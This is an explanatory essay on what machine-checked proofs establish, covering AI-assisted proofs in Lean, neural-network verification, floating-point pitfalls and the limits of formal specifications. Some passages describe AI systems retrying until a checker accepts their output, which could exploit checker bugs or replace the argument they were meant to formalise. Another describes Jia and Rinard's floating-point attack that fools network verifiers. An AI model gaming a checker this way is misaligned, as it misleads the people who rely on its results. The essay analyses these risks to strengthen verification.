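Alpöge has said openly that he understands little of the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes a footnote in which he says he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". According to Mint, he said he was publishing a complete argument before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Maier wrote a few days later that nobody could explain the proof from end to end.

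Many reports said that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has since said this was a joke. He also wrote that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and that much of it might be unnecessary.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. All six kernels accepted the proof when Rubinstein checked it. But people don't necessarily understand a proof because it is shorter. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the argument for human readers, with the help of several AI models. The second draft has 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from one inequality, which rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove.

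Mathematicians nonetheless seem nearly certain of the theorem. James Maynard, at Oxford, put his confidence at 98 or 99%, and Sutherland put the chance of anything "fishy" at about zero. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the website of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

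This is a precedent for trusting a result that nobody understands. People believe the argument because a kernel they understand accepted it as a proof of a statement they also understand. They didn't have to trust Claude, which is itself a learned formula that people can't explain. An AI model may produce thousands of bad arguments on the way to a good one, and the certificate covers only these five theorems, not the next thing Claude writes.

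### What people still have to trust

Someone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it still relies on the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms, the kernel and the hardware.

Hardware faults are probably the smallest worry in this case, since it's hard to see how flipped bits could have given dozens of people on different machines the same file.

Bugs in kernels are more of a concern. The developers of Coq, now called Rocq, keep a public list of bugs that could have let someone prove a contradiction. One of them was in a fast evaluator that could mix up the cases of a definition with more than 256 cases. Such a bug matters even if it affects only definitions that nobody would normally write, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

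Independent checkers are a good defence against this. As an invented example, suppose that each of three checkers wrongly accepts a proof one time in a thousand, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are wrong is then one in a billion. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the formal statement doesn't say what mathematicians meant. With one checker, the chance that something has gone wrong is about 1.1%. With three it is about 1.0000001%, and adding more can't bring it below 1%, because they would all be checking the same wrong statement. Understanding AI wrote that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is true of the steps of the proof, but the formal statement could still differ from what mathematicians meant.

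The one-in-a-billion figure also assumes that the checkers fail independently. Checkers that implement the same rules would share any flaw in those rules, so it helps that con-leche and con-ron come with proofs that they are sound. An AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its work might also stumble on a bug in Lean that no human would have found. Lean's own kernel would then be much less reliable on that proof than its record suggests. A checker that the system didn't use in its search should still catch the mistake, unless it has the same bug.

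More software can't remove the risk that the formal statement misstates the intended claim, so people have to read it and compare it with what they already know. This is feasible for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state in Lean, but it would be much harder for a claim about the physical world. Maier reports that volunteers also tested the statement indirectly, by combining Alpöge's theorem with an existing Lean proof to derive Robin's inequality. According to this inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln ln n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Mathematicians already knew that this was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the formal statement had mistakenly been much weaker than the hypothesis, the inequality probably wouldn't have followed from it.

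### A paper and a proof that don't match

Even when the statement is right, Lean certifies only the formal proof, which may differ from the one that people read. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that one of the company's AI systems had proved that it could. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

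Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the written proof with the Lean version and found that they don't correspond. They introduce the problem with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the proof they started with is still wrong.

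Two of the mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code concern bounds. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma and doesn't prove it. The extra derivative is needed because the Lean proof sums terms that shrink as the inverse fourth power of a frequency, while the paper uses the inverse cube. Elsewhere, the paper bounds an effect of pressure using only the size of the difference between two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses a different argument.

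Bastounis and colleagues explain how an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can end up proving the theorem with a different argument. The system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. Nothing in this process rewards the system for preserving the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another.

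They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The main theorem may need only a weaker lemma, and the paper's stronger version may also be true. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But this result is about the worst cases, and it doesn't rule out people comparing a particular paper with a particular body of code. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, two weeks of detailed checking revealed the mismatch.

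Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* adds that the company thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs, and that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem. If OpenAI and Hansen are both right, mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but they still have to referee the paper in the ordinary way. Anyone who reads the paper to learn why a smooth flow can break down may be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

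## Proving properties of trained neural networks

A trained network is a fixed formula, so people can prove theorems about it. Network verification means proving that every input meeting one stated condition gives an output meeting another. The two conditions together are called the specification. People can write a specification without knowing why the network works, and a program can sometimes prove that the network satisfies it.

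### One small proof, done four ways

The two-unit payroll network computes y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1). Suppose someone wants to prove that y is at most 0.3 whenever both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The claim is true, but nobody could prove it by testing every pair of inputs, because there are infinitely many.

Interval arithmetic requires the least computation. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.2, and their sum is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats the two units as independent when they can never both be positive.

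Splitting the problem into cases avoids this. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 0.2, so y is at most 0.2. If x1 is smaller, then h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 0.2, so y is again at most 0.2.

A third method tracks how each bound depends on the inputs. While x1 − x2 stays between −0.2 and 0.2, h1 never exceeds ½(x1 − x2) + 0.1, the straight line joining the unit's values at the two ends of that range. Likewise, h2 never exceeds ½(x2 − x1) + 0.1. Adding the two bounds cancels x1 and x2, so h1 + h2 is at most 0.2, and no splitting is needed.

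Someone who has noticed that y is the distance between x1 and x2 can prove the bound in one line, because two numbers in an interval of length 0.2 can't be more than 0.2 apart. The same argument works for every other range of inputs, whereas the other methods need a new calculation for each range. But computers can apply those methods to networks that nobody understands.

### Sound and complete methods

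A verification method is sound if it never declares that a property holds when it doesn't. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that violates it. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the bound of 0.4 shows. Trying a million random inputs and declaring success is unsound. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe the usual trade-off in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*: complete methods give precise answers but struggle with large networks, while incomplete methods handle size better but raise false alarms.

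Splitting into cases gives a complete method for any network built from max(0, x). Once each unit is fixed as on (passing its total through) or off (giving 0), the network is a straight-line rule, and standard algorithms can find its largest value. However, a network with k units can have up to 2^k cases, which means up to 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Many combinations are impossible, such as both units of the payroll network being on, but the program has to work out which ones.

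### Networks for avoiding collisions

The best-known early example involves ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether and how sharply to turn to avoid another aircraft. It used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for the limited hardware on board, so engineers developed a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units, takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five possible instructions.

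Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that couldn't rule out a bad instruction in an encounter they hadn't simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to rule out such instructions with a program that splits a unit into cases only after several attempts to proceed without splitting it. They found that splitting about a tenth of the units often produced bounds that determined which case applied to each of the others.

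They checked ten properties. They proved that all 42 networks they tested for one purpose never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property, concerning a distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, but ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table, confirming a fault that simulations had hinted at. One property failed in 35 networks, but they later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the fault lay in the property they had specified.

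Katz and colleagues also proved that verification is hard in general. They started from a type of puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks for a way to set some switches so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". A network can represent each condition by computing

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

where each q is 1 if that alternative holds and 0 if it doesn't. The result is 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 otherwise. If the network adds up these results, the total can equal the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution. (The full proof also forces the inputs to be close to 0 or 1.)

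This makes the search for a counterexample NP-complete. A method that always did it quickly could also be used to quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. The result is about the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular network. But it does suggest that a proof that no counterexample exists may be enormous, even though a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it.

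### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, thirteen tools competed, and three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

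The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with straight-line bounds like those in the third method above, and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code.

These are some of the results:

| Networks | Constants in each | What the tools had to settle | Best result |
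|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Whether the instructions satisfy ten properties | 186 of 186 |
| Predictors of how long aircraft parts will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | Whether predictions stay in range, and move the right way, when sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | Whether the car in the image is at the requested distance, as judged by a second network | 20 of 21 |
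| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Whether small changes to the pixels can alter the label | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify | Not listed | The same, on problems chosen to include very hard ones | 38 of 60 |

The number of constants in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The image generators include the second-largest network in the table's source, but they have only five inputs, whose ranges a program can divide into smaller ones. The classifiers in the fourth row have 3,072 inputs each, one for each colour value of each pixel. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million constants, and its problems range from those that allow changes to one pixel value to those that allow changes to all 150,528.

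Most of these specifications concern local robustness, the property that no small change to a particular input alters the network's label for it. Katz and colleagues had already found that robustness to larger changes can take much longer to prove. For one ACAS Xu input, they proved robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in 6 seconds, but needed about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but it may then make more mistakes. The competition's hard classifiers include one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It labels about 57% of the test photographs correctly. For 35% of the test photographs, a tool could prove that the label is correct and would stay correct if any of the pixels changed, each by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. With a limit of 2/255, a similar network labelled 84% correctly,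 with proofs for 66%. Each proof covers only one test photograph and small changes to it, so the proofs don't extend to new photographs.

Proving properties of networks that process language is even harder. One set of problems uses a network with about 4,000 constants that sorts sentences, for example to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network that takes this list as input. The competition also includes vision transformers, which use the same kind of design as language models, but the researchers who proposed them kept them to about 70,000 constants so that the tools might be able to verify them.

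Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. One unfinished tool produced 955 of these answers, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Even the winner produced one, while Vibecheck produced none.

Ladner and colleagues usually don't know in advance whether a property holds. When verification tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. If every tool wrongly reported that a property held, nobody would notice. Researchers therefore include some test problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and others made from logic puzzles whose answers they know.

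These tools don't yet provide the kind of assurance that Lean's kernel does, because a verifier is a large program that usually outputs a result without a proof that a smaller program could check. Requiring such proofs is one of the organisers' long-term goals.

### A short formula from an opaque source

Verification is much easier when an opaque network proposes a short formula and people only need a proof about the formula. A good example comes from the study of stability. Consider two quantities, x and y, that change over time according to

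x' = −x³ − y

y' = x − y³

where x' and y' are their rates of change. Both are zero when x and y are zero, so the system can rest there. An engineer might want to know whether it will always return to rest, wherever it starts.

In 1892, Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove this without solving the equations. One looks for a function V that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else and unlimited far away, and that always decreases as the system moves. V works like the height of a marble rolling down into a bowl. Nobody has a general method for finding such a function, but checking one can be easy. For V = x² + y², the rate of change is

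V' = 2x·x' + 2y·y'

= 2x(−x³ − y) + 2y(x − y³)

= −2x⁴ − 2xy + 2xy − 2y⁴

= −2x⁴ − 2y⁴

This is negative everywhere except at the resting point, so the system always returns to rest.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained transformers to guess a Lyapunov function for a system from its equations. To get enough solved examples, they chose a function first and then constructed a system for which it was a Lyapunov function. The transformers solved 99% of held-out problems made in the same way and 73% of problems made differently. Adding 300 easier examples to the training data raised the second figure to 84%.

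They then tried random systems with no known Lyapunov function. Their models found one for 10.1% of the polynomial systems, compared with 2.1% for the best existing methods. The models also found one for 12.7% of the non-polynomial systems, for which no general algorithm exists. Some of the remaining systems may not have a Lyapunov function.

A success rate of about 10% would be far too low if people had to trust the network's answers without checking them. Here a separate check can reject the wrong guesses, as Lean does with bad proofs, so they only waste time. A correct V also helps people understand the system, because it identifies a quantity that keeps shrinking, but it doesn't show how the transformer found it.

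Other researchers use a network as V, or as a similar certificate that a system will stay within safe limits. People can't understand that certificate either, so they need a verifier to check it. The 2026 competition included twelve problems of this kind, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 constants. Three tools settled all twelve, and half of the certificates were wrong. In another set of problems, the task is to determine whether a controller keeps a simplified drone stable. A small network trained to approximate the drone's movement serves as the equations of motion, so any error in that approximation carries over to the proof.

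### Proving that a transformer is accurate

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove that a network gets most answers right, which is closer to what people usually want from one. They chose a task where this is a purely mathematical question: a small transformer has to pick the largest of a few whole numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and each has a definite right answer.

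The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list and count the mistakes. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64. There would be more than 10^18 lists of ten numbers.

A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works. In these transformers, a part called an attention head sets how much weight each number in the list gets. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to into the output. A proof can therefore use the weight each number gets, and how reliably the network copies it, to show which lists the network must get right without running every list. This is easy for a list whose largest numbers are 60 and 12. It is harder for one with 41 and 40, because the weights are closer and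 a small error could change the output.

The researchers devised 102 ways to construct such proofs and applied them to transformers trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than running the network on every list would show. They also seemed both to require and to provide more understanding, which the researchers measured partly by how much of the network's behaviour a proof still had to check by brute force. When proofs relied on an account of the network's mechanism, more faithful accounts gave better guarantees.

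The payroll network shows the same thing on a tiny scale, since its shortest proof used the fact that y is a distance. But the straight-line bounds also reached 0.2 without using that fact, so a proof can avoid checking every case without relying on understanding. Gross and colleagues found this tendency among their own proofs for one simple task, and a better automatic method might weaken it.

They also identified an obstacle to using this approach on bigger networks. Once the main mechanism is described, the constants still contain small leftovers that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect. Suppose there are 100 leftovers, each of which pushes the output up or down by 0.01. If their directions are random, they will mostly cancel and the total will typically be about 0.1, but a proof based only on their size has to allow for a total of 1. In a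 network with many layers, each layer's allowance feeds into the next, so the guarantee can soon become worthless.

This is a strong argument against expecting such proofs for large language models. Getting short proofs for a toy transformer required working out its mechanism in detail, and nobody has an equally complete account of a large model. Dolcetti and colleagues note that language models can have hundreds of billions of constants, and that even defining the properties one would want to prove about generated text is difficult. For example, "a helpful answer" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest of these four numbers".

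Recent work covers larger transformers by proving, or nearly proving, much narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verification method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million constants. The method checks whether the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing a particular input change slightly. It estimates how far the output could move and doubles the estimate for safety. A multiplier of 1.5 had allowed some false guarantees. With a multiplier of 2, random tests and deliberate attacks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no false guarantees in 450 trials, but the share of cases certified at the main setting fell from 54% to 40%.

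The multiplier's safety therefore rests on tests, so these results aren't proofs in the strict sense. They also cover only the regions around 150 sampled inputs, while GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 4 × 10^37 possible eight-token inputs. Verifiers have improved since 2017 and will probably handle local robustness in still larger networks, but there is little sign so far of a way to prove that a large language model behaves well on all its inputs.

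### When rounding breaks a proof

Most of these proofs treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. The program people run uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so a property proved for the formula may not hold for the program.

Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1:

h = max(0, x + 16,777,216)

y = h − 16,777,216

By ordinary algebra, y always equals x, so if x is at least 0.5, y is too. But in the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. A computer that rounds to the nearest available number will store h as 16,777,216 for every x in the range, so y will always be 0. If the program subtracted 16,777,216 before adding x, it would get the right answer. The order of the operations doesn't affect the algebra, but it can vary with the software or hardware.

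Real networks rarely contain anything so extreme, but *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that smaller errors can matter too. Working with image classifiers, Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of an image until a supposedly complete verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter its label. They then searched near the limit of the certified range and found images that the running network misclassified. They also constructed a network that fooled an incomplete verifier. An attacker could use such methods to find failures that a certificate is supposed to rule out.

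The verifier's arithmetic can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error grew too large, but they acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness.

The competition has had to decide what counts as a counterexample when the numbers are this close. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers ran every proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the software and required its input to lie exactly within the stated limits. If the output broke the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the result didn't count against tools that had proved the property.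 Ladner and colleagues accept that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the software.

One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to include the network's own rounding errors in the bounds. This makes the bounds slightly looser, so a tool may fail to prove some true properties. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, has a mode that its developers describe as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors but not on faster graphics processors. Developers can also require a margin. If a proof shows that the correct label's score is at least 0.01 higher than any other, and a separate argument shows that rounding changes each score by at most 0.001, rounding cannot change the label.

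Katz and colleagues suggested having the verifier produce a proof that another program could check with exact arithmetic. That would catch the verifier's rounding errors, but the proof would still need to describe the arithmetic used by the program that people run.

Engineers can also avoid most of the problem by building networks that use whole numbers, which computers can add exactly unless they get too large. The competition includes three road-sign classifiers whose constants are all or mostly 1 or −1. The one that uses only these constants recognised 81.5% of German signs. The two that also use some ordinary constants recognised more than 95%, but they took larger images as input.

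## Whether a valid proof makes a prediction correct

Katz and colleagues proved that their collision-avoidance networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations. The proof covers only the networks' arithmetic. Avoiding a collision also depends on the aircraft's sensors correctly measuring the distance to the other aircraft.

A prediction is a claim about the world, so any valid argument for it needs at least one premise about the world. The argument guarantees that the prediction is correct only if all its premises are true. It can still be valid when a premise is false, and the prediction may then be wrong. A valid argument therefore gives no more reason to trust a prediction than there is to trust its premises.

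### How doubts add up

Suppose the payroll office has a machine-checked proof that its two-unit network computes |x1 − x2|. A clerk wants to conclude that one worker's pay slip shows the right number of hours. She also needs five premises that no proof about the network can supply:

- The clock was right when the shift began.
- The clock was right when it ended.
- The shift didn't cross midnight.
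- The worker took no unpaid break.
- Nobody else clocked in or out for her.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Ernest Adams found that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion, meaning the probability that it is false, is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If the clerk is 95% sure of each of the five premises, their uncertainties add up to 25%, so she can be sure only that the pay slip is at least 75% likely to be correct.

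The rule holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false, since the sum counts any overlap more than once. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates this with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 times as long as their matchbox. To fit in the box lengthwise, they must overlap by at least 0.7 of its length. Similarly, if two premises have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

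If the clerk knew that the five possible mistakes were independent, she could multiply the premises' probabilities and get about 77%, but Adams's rule doesn't need that assumption. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, say the bound can't be improved in general when the conclusion depends on every premise, since the mistakes might never coincide. The 75% is only a minimum, because the pay slip can be right even when two premises are false, as when the clock was ten minutes fast at both ends of the shift.

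The mathematical premise was already close to certain, so the clerk would gain little from having more programs check the proof and would do better to check the clock.

When a proof has many premises, each can be almost certain and the conclusion still false. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" is almost certain, and so is the same claim about every other ticket. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Adams and Levine show that a conclusion can remain probable if it doesn't need every premise to be true. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people say in a telephone survey that they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers, so its chance of being wrong could be as high as 100%. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats fails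 only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. On average at most 0.629 of them are, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 0.629/30, or about 2%.

Reading a proof can still make someone more confident of its conclusion, because she may have believed the premises without noticing what followed from them. But if the conclusion seems clearly false, a valid proof gives her a reason to doubt the premises instead.

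### The dispute over verified programs

Computer scientists long debated what a proof can establish about a program. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result, and find mistakes along the way. They thought proofs about programs were so long and dull that nobody would read them, so these proofs would never earn the same kind of trust. They also pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from this idea to a formal specification must itself be informal.

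Defenders of verification replied that nobody needs to read a proof that a machine can check. They have largely won that part of the argument. Mathematicians accept Gonthier's machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, for example. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the specification captures what people wanted.

Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the model of the world on which both depend is accurate. One of his examples is an American early-warning station in Greenland, which reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof could confirm that a program correctly follows the rule that strong echoes from beyond the horizon mean missiles, but the program would still report the rising moon as an attack.

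James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof is about abstract symbols, whereas a running program is a physical process, and that people can learn only from experience whether a chip behaves as the axioms require. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal, calling the article ill-informed and irresponsible. They and others objected that nobody in the field had claimed a proof could guarantee what hardware would do. The logician Jon Barwise noted in 1989 that much the same argument applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge relies on a model of steel, but the calculation is still worth doing.

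Other defenders extended their proofs to compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the machine, and to processor designs. They then had to assume only that the logic gates worked, not that the whole computer did. Such a proof reduces some of the uncertainties that Adams's rule adds up, but Fetzer was right that it can't remove them all.

Later tests suggest that proofs do prevent the mistakes they cover, so the premises are the place to look for others. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing compilers with randomly generated code and finding bugs in every one. In CompCert, most of which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had formally verified, the bugs were in the parts that the proofs didn't cover. About six years of processor time turned up no wrong translations in the verified core. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that coordinate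 several computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs were about. The bugs came from sources such as mistaken assumptions about the network and the operating system, and errors in specifications and in the verification tools.

### Reading a specification

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, cite Nancy Leveson's observation that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in implementing them. People can check a specification for unsafe requirements only if they can work out what it permits. Many researchers assume this is easy with formal specifications, because every symbol has a definite meaning.

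*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. None had tested it on people other than their authors. The researchers then ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

The participants looked at positions in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without meeting any red players, who didn't move. Each position came with a specification that limited the plans the blue team could follow. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

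It can be hard to see what a set of rules allows. In an invented example, a player must avoid all red players, reach the flag by step 20 and be at home at some time between steps 0 and 30. A player that starts at home meets the last condition before moving, so it can take the flag and never bring it back.

Each participant judged 30 specifications and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would get about 33% right. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would get about 50% right, more than the average participant. Participants were biased towards approving specifications. They were usually right about those that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which a safety check needs to catch.

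Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods tended to be somewhat more accurate. They were also very confident, and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the later experiment, Hurley and colleagues tried to help people by having them work through examples. Some of the 55 participants had to draw three winning paths before approving a specification, or one losing path before rejecting it. Overall, participants chose correctly between two answers 65% of the time. Drawing paths made no significant difference, even with feedback on whether the paths obeyed the rules.

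Neither experiment reproduces the work of a professional who checks specifications every day. The tasks were new to all participants, and the first study included few experts. But real specifications are harder to check. Siu told MIT News that the rules in the experiment were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The results give little support to the idea that a person can make an opaque controller trustworthy by reading the formal rules it obeys.

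### Deriving a fitted formula from axioms

Scientists often trust an equation more if it fits their measurements and also follows from an accepted theory. AI-Descartes, a system built mainly by researchers at IBM, looks for such equations. *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

The first part of the system performs symbolic regression, which searches for short equations that fit the data. It combines variables and constants using operations such as addition, division and square roots, and returns several candidates. The second part is an automated theorem prover, which tries to derive each candidate from axioms that people supply for the subject. If it can show that a candidate doesn't follow, it estimates how far the candidate's outputs are from those of a formula that does. The researchers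 assume that the axioms are consistent and include everything needed to explain the phenomenon.

They tried the system on Kepler's third law, which relates the time p that two bodies take to orbit each other to their distance d and masses m1 and m2. The derivation is short. Both bodies circle their common centre of mass, so the second is at a distance of m1·d/(m1 + m2) from it. If w is the speed of rotation, balancing gravity against the centrifugal force gives

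G·m1·m2/d² = m2 × m1·d/(m1 + m2) × w².

Hence w² = G(m1 + m2)/d³. Since p = 2π/w,

p = √(4π²d³ / (G(m1 + m2))).

None of the fitted equations followed exactly from the axioms, but some came close. For the eight planets of the solar system, the best candidate was p = √(0.1319d³), in suitable units. It is within about 0.5% of the theory over the range of the data, but it leaves out the masses. The Sun is so much heavier than any planet that the total mass is nearly the same for all eight, so the effect of mass couldn't be inferred from the data. Around a star twice as heavy as the Sun, the formula would give periods about 41% too long.

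The theory was most useful for pairs of stars, where there were only five examples. The candidate that fitted best was off by at most 0.15%, but it was a jumble of terms that depended on both masses and the distance in the wrong way. Another candidate, √(d³/(0.9967m1 + m2)), was off by up to 0.53%, so someone choosing by fit alone would have rejected it. But the prover showed that it stayed within 0.2% of the theory throughout the range of the data, and it also depended correctly on all three variables.

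The second test concerned time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks in Einstein's theory of relativity, and used atomic clock measurements at speeds of up to about 36 metres per second. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the system didn't recover Einstein's formula but found that the effect was about −0.00563v², in parts per million billion. The prover showed that this was within 2% of Einstein's formula for speeds from 37 metres per second to 100 million metres per second. The fit alone gave no reason to expect this agreement. The agreement fails close to the speed of light, where the fitted formula predicts that a clock slows by only about half, whereas Einstein's predicts that it almost stops.

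The researchers then replaced an axiom with a false one. Imagine a clock that ticks each time a pulse of light crosses a gap of width D between two mirrors. If the clock moves sideways at speed v, the light has to travel diagonally, and in a time t it covers √(D² + v²t²). Einstein's axiom fixes the speed of light at c, so the longer path takes more time and the clock ticks more slowly. The false axiom treats light like a ball thrown from a moving train and gives it a speed of √(c² + v²). Then

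D² + v²t² = (c² + v²)t²,

so t = D/c, just as for a clock at rest. Moving clocks don't slow down.

The theorem prover confirmed that the false axioms didn't contradict one another. A proof from these axioms that moving clocks keep normal time would have been as valid as a proof of Einstein's formula. But no equation fitted to the measurements was compatible with the axioms, even over the range of speeds measured. The researchers could reject the axioms only because they had measurements.

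The third test shows how the two kinds of evidence can pull apart. In 1918 Irving Langmuir proposed a theory of how gas sticks to a surface. It treats the surface as S identical sites, each of which can hold one molecule. Molecules land on empty sites at a rate proportional to the pressure p, and leave at a rate proportional to the number q of filled sites. When the rates balance, a·p·(S − q) = b·q for some constants a and b. Writing K for a/b gives

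q = S·K·p/(1 + K·p).

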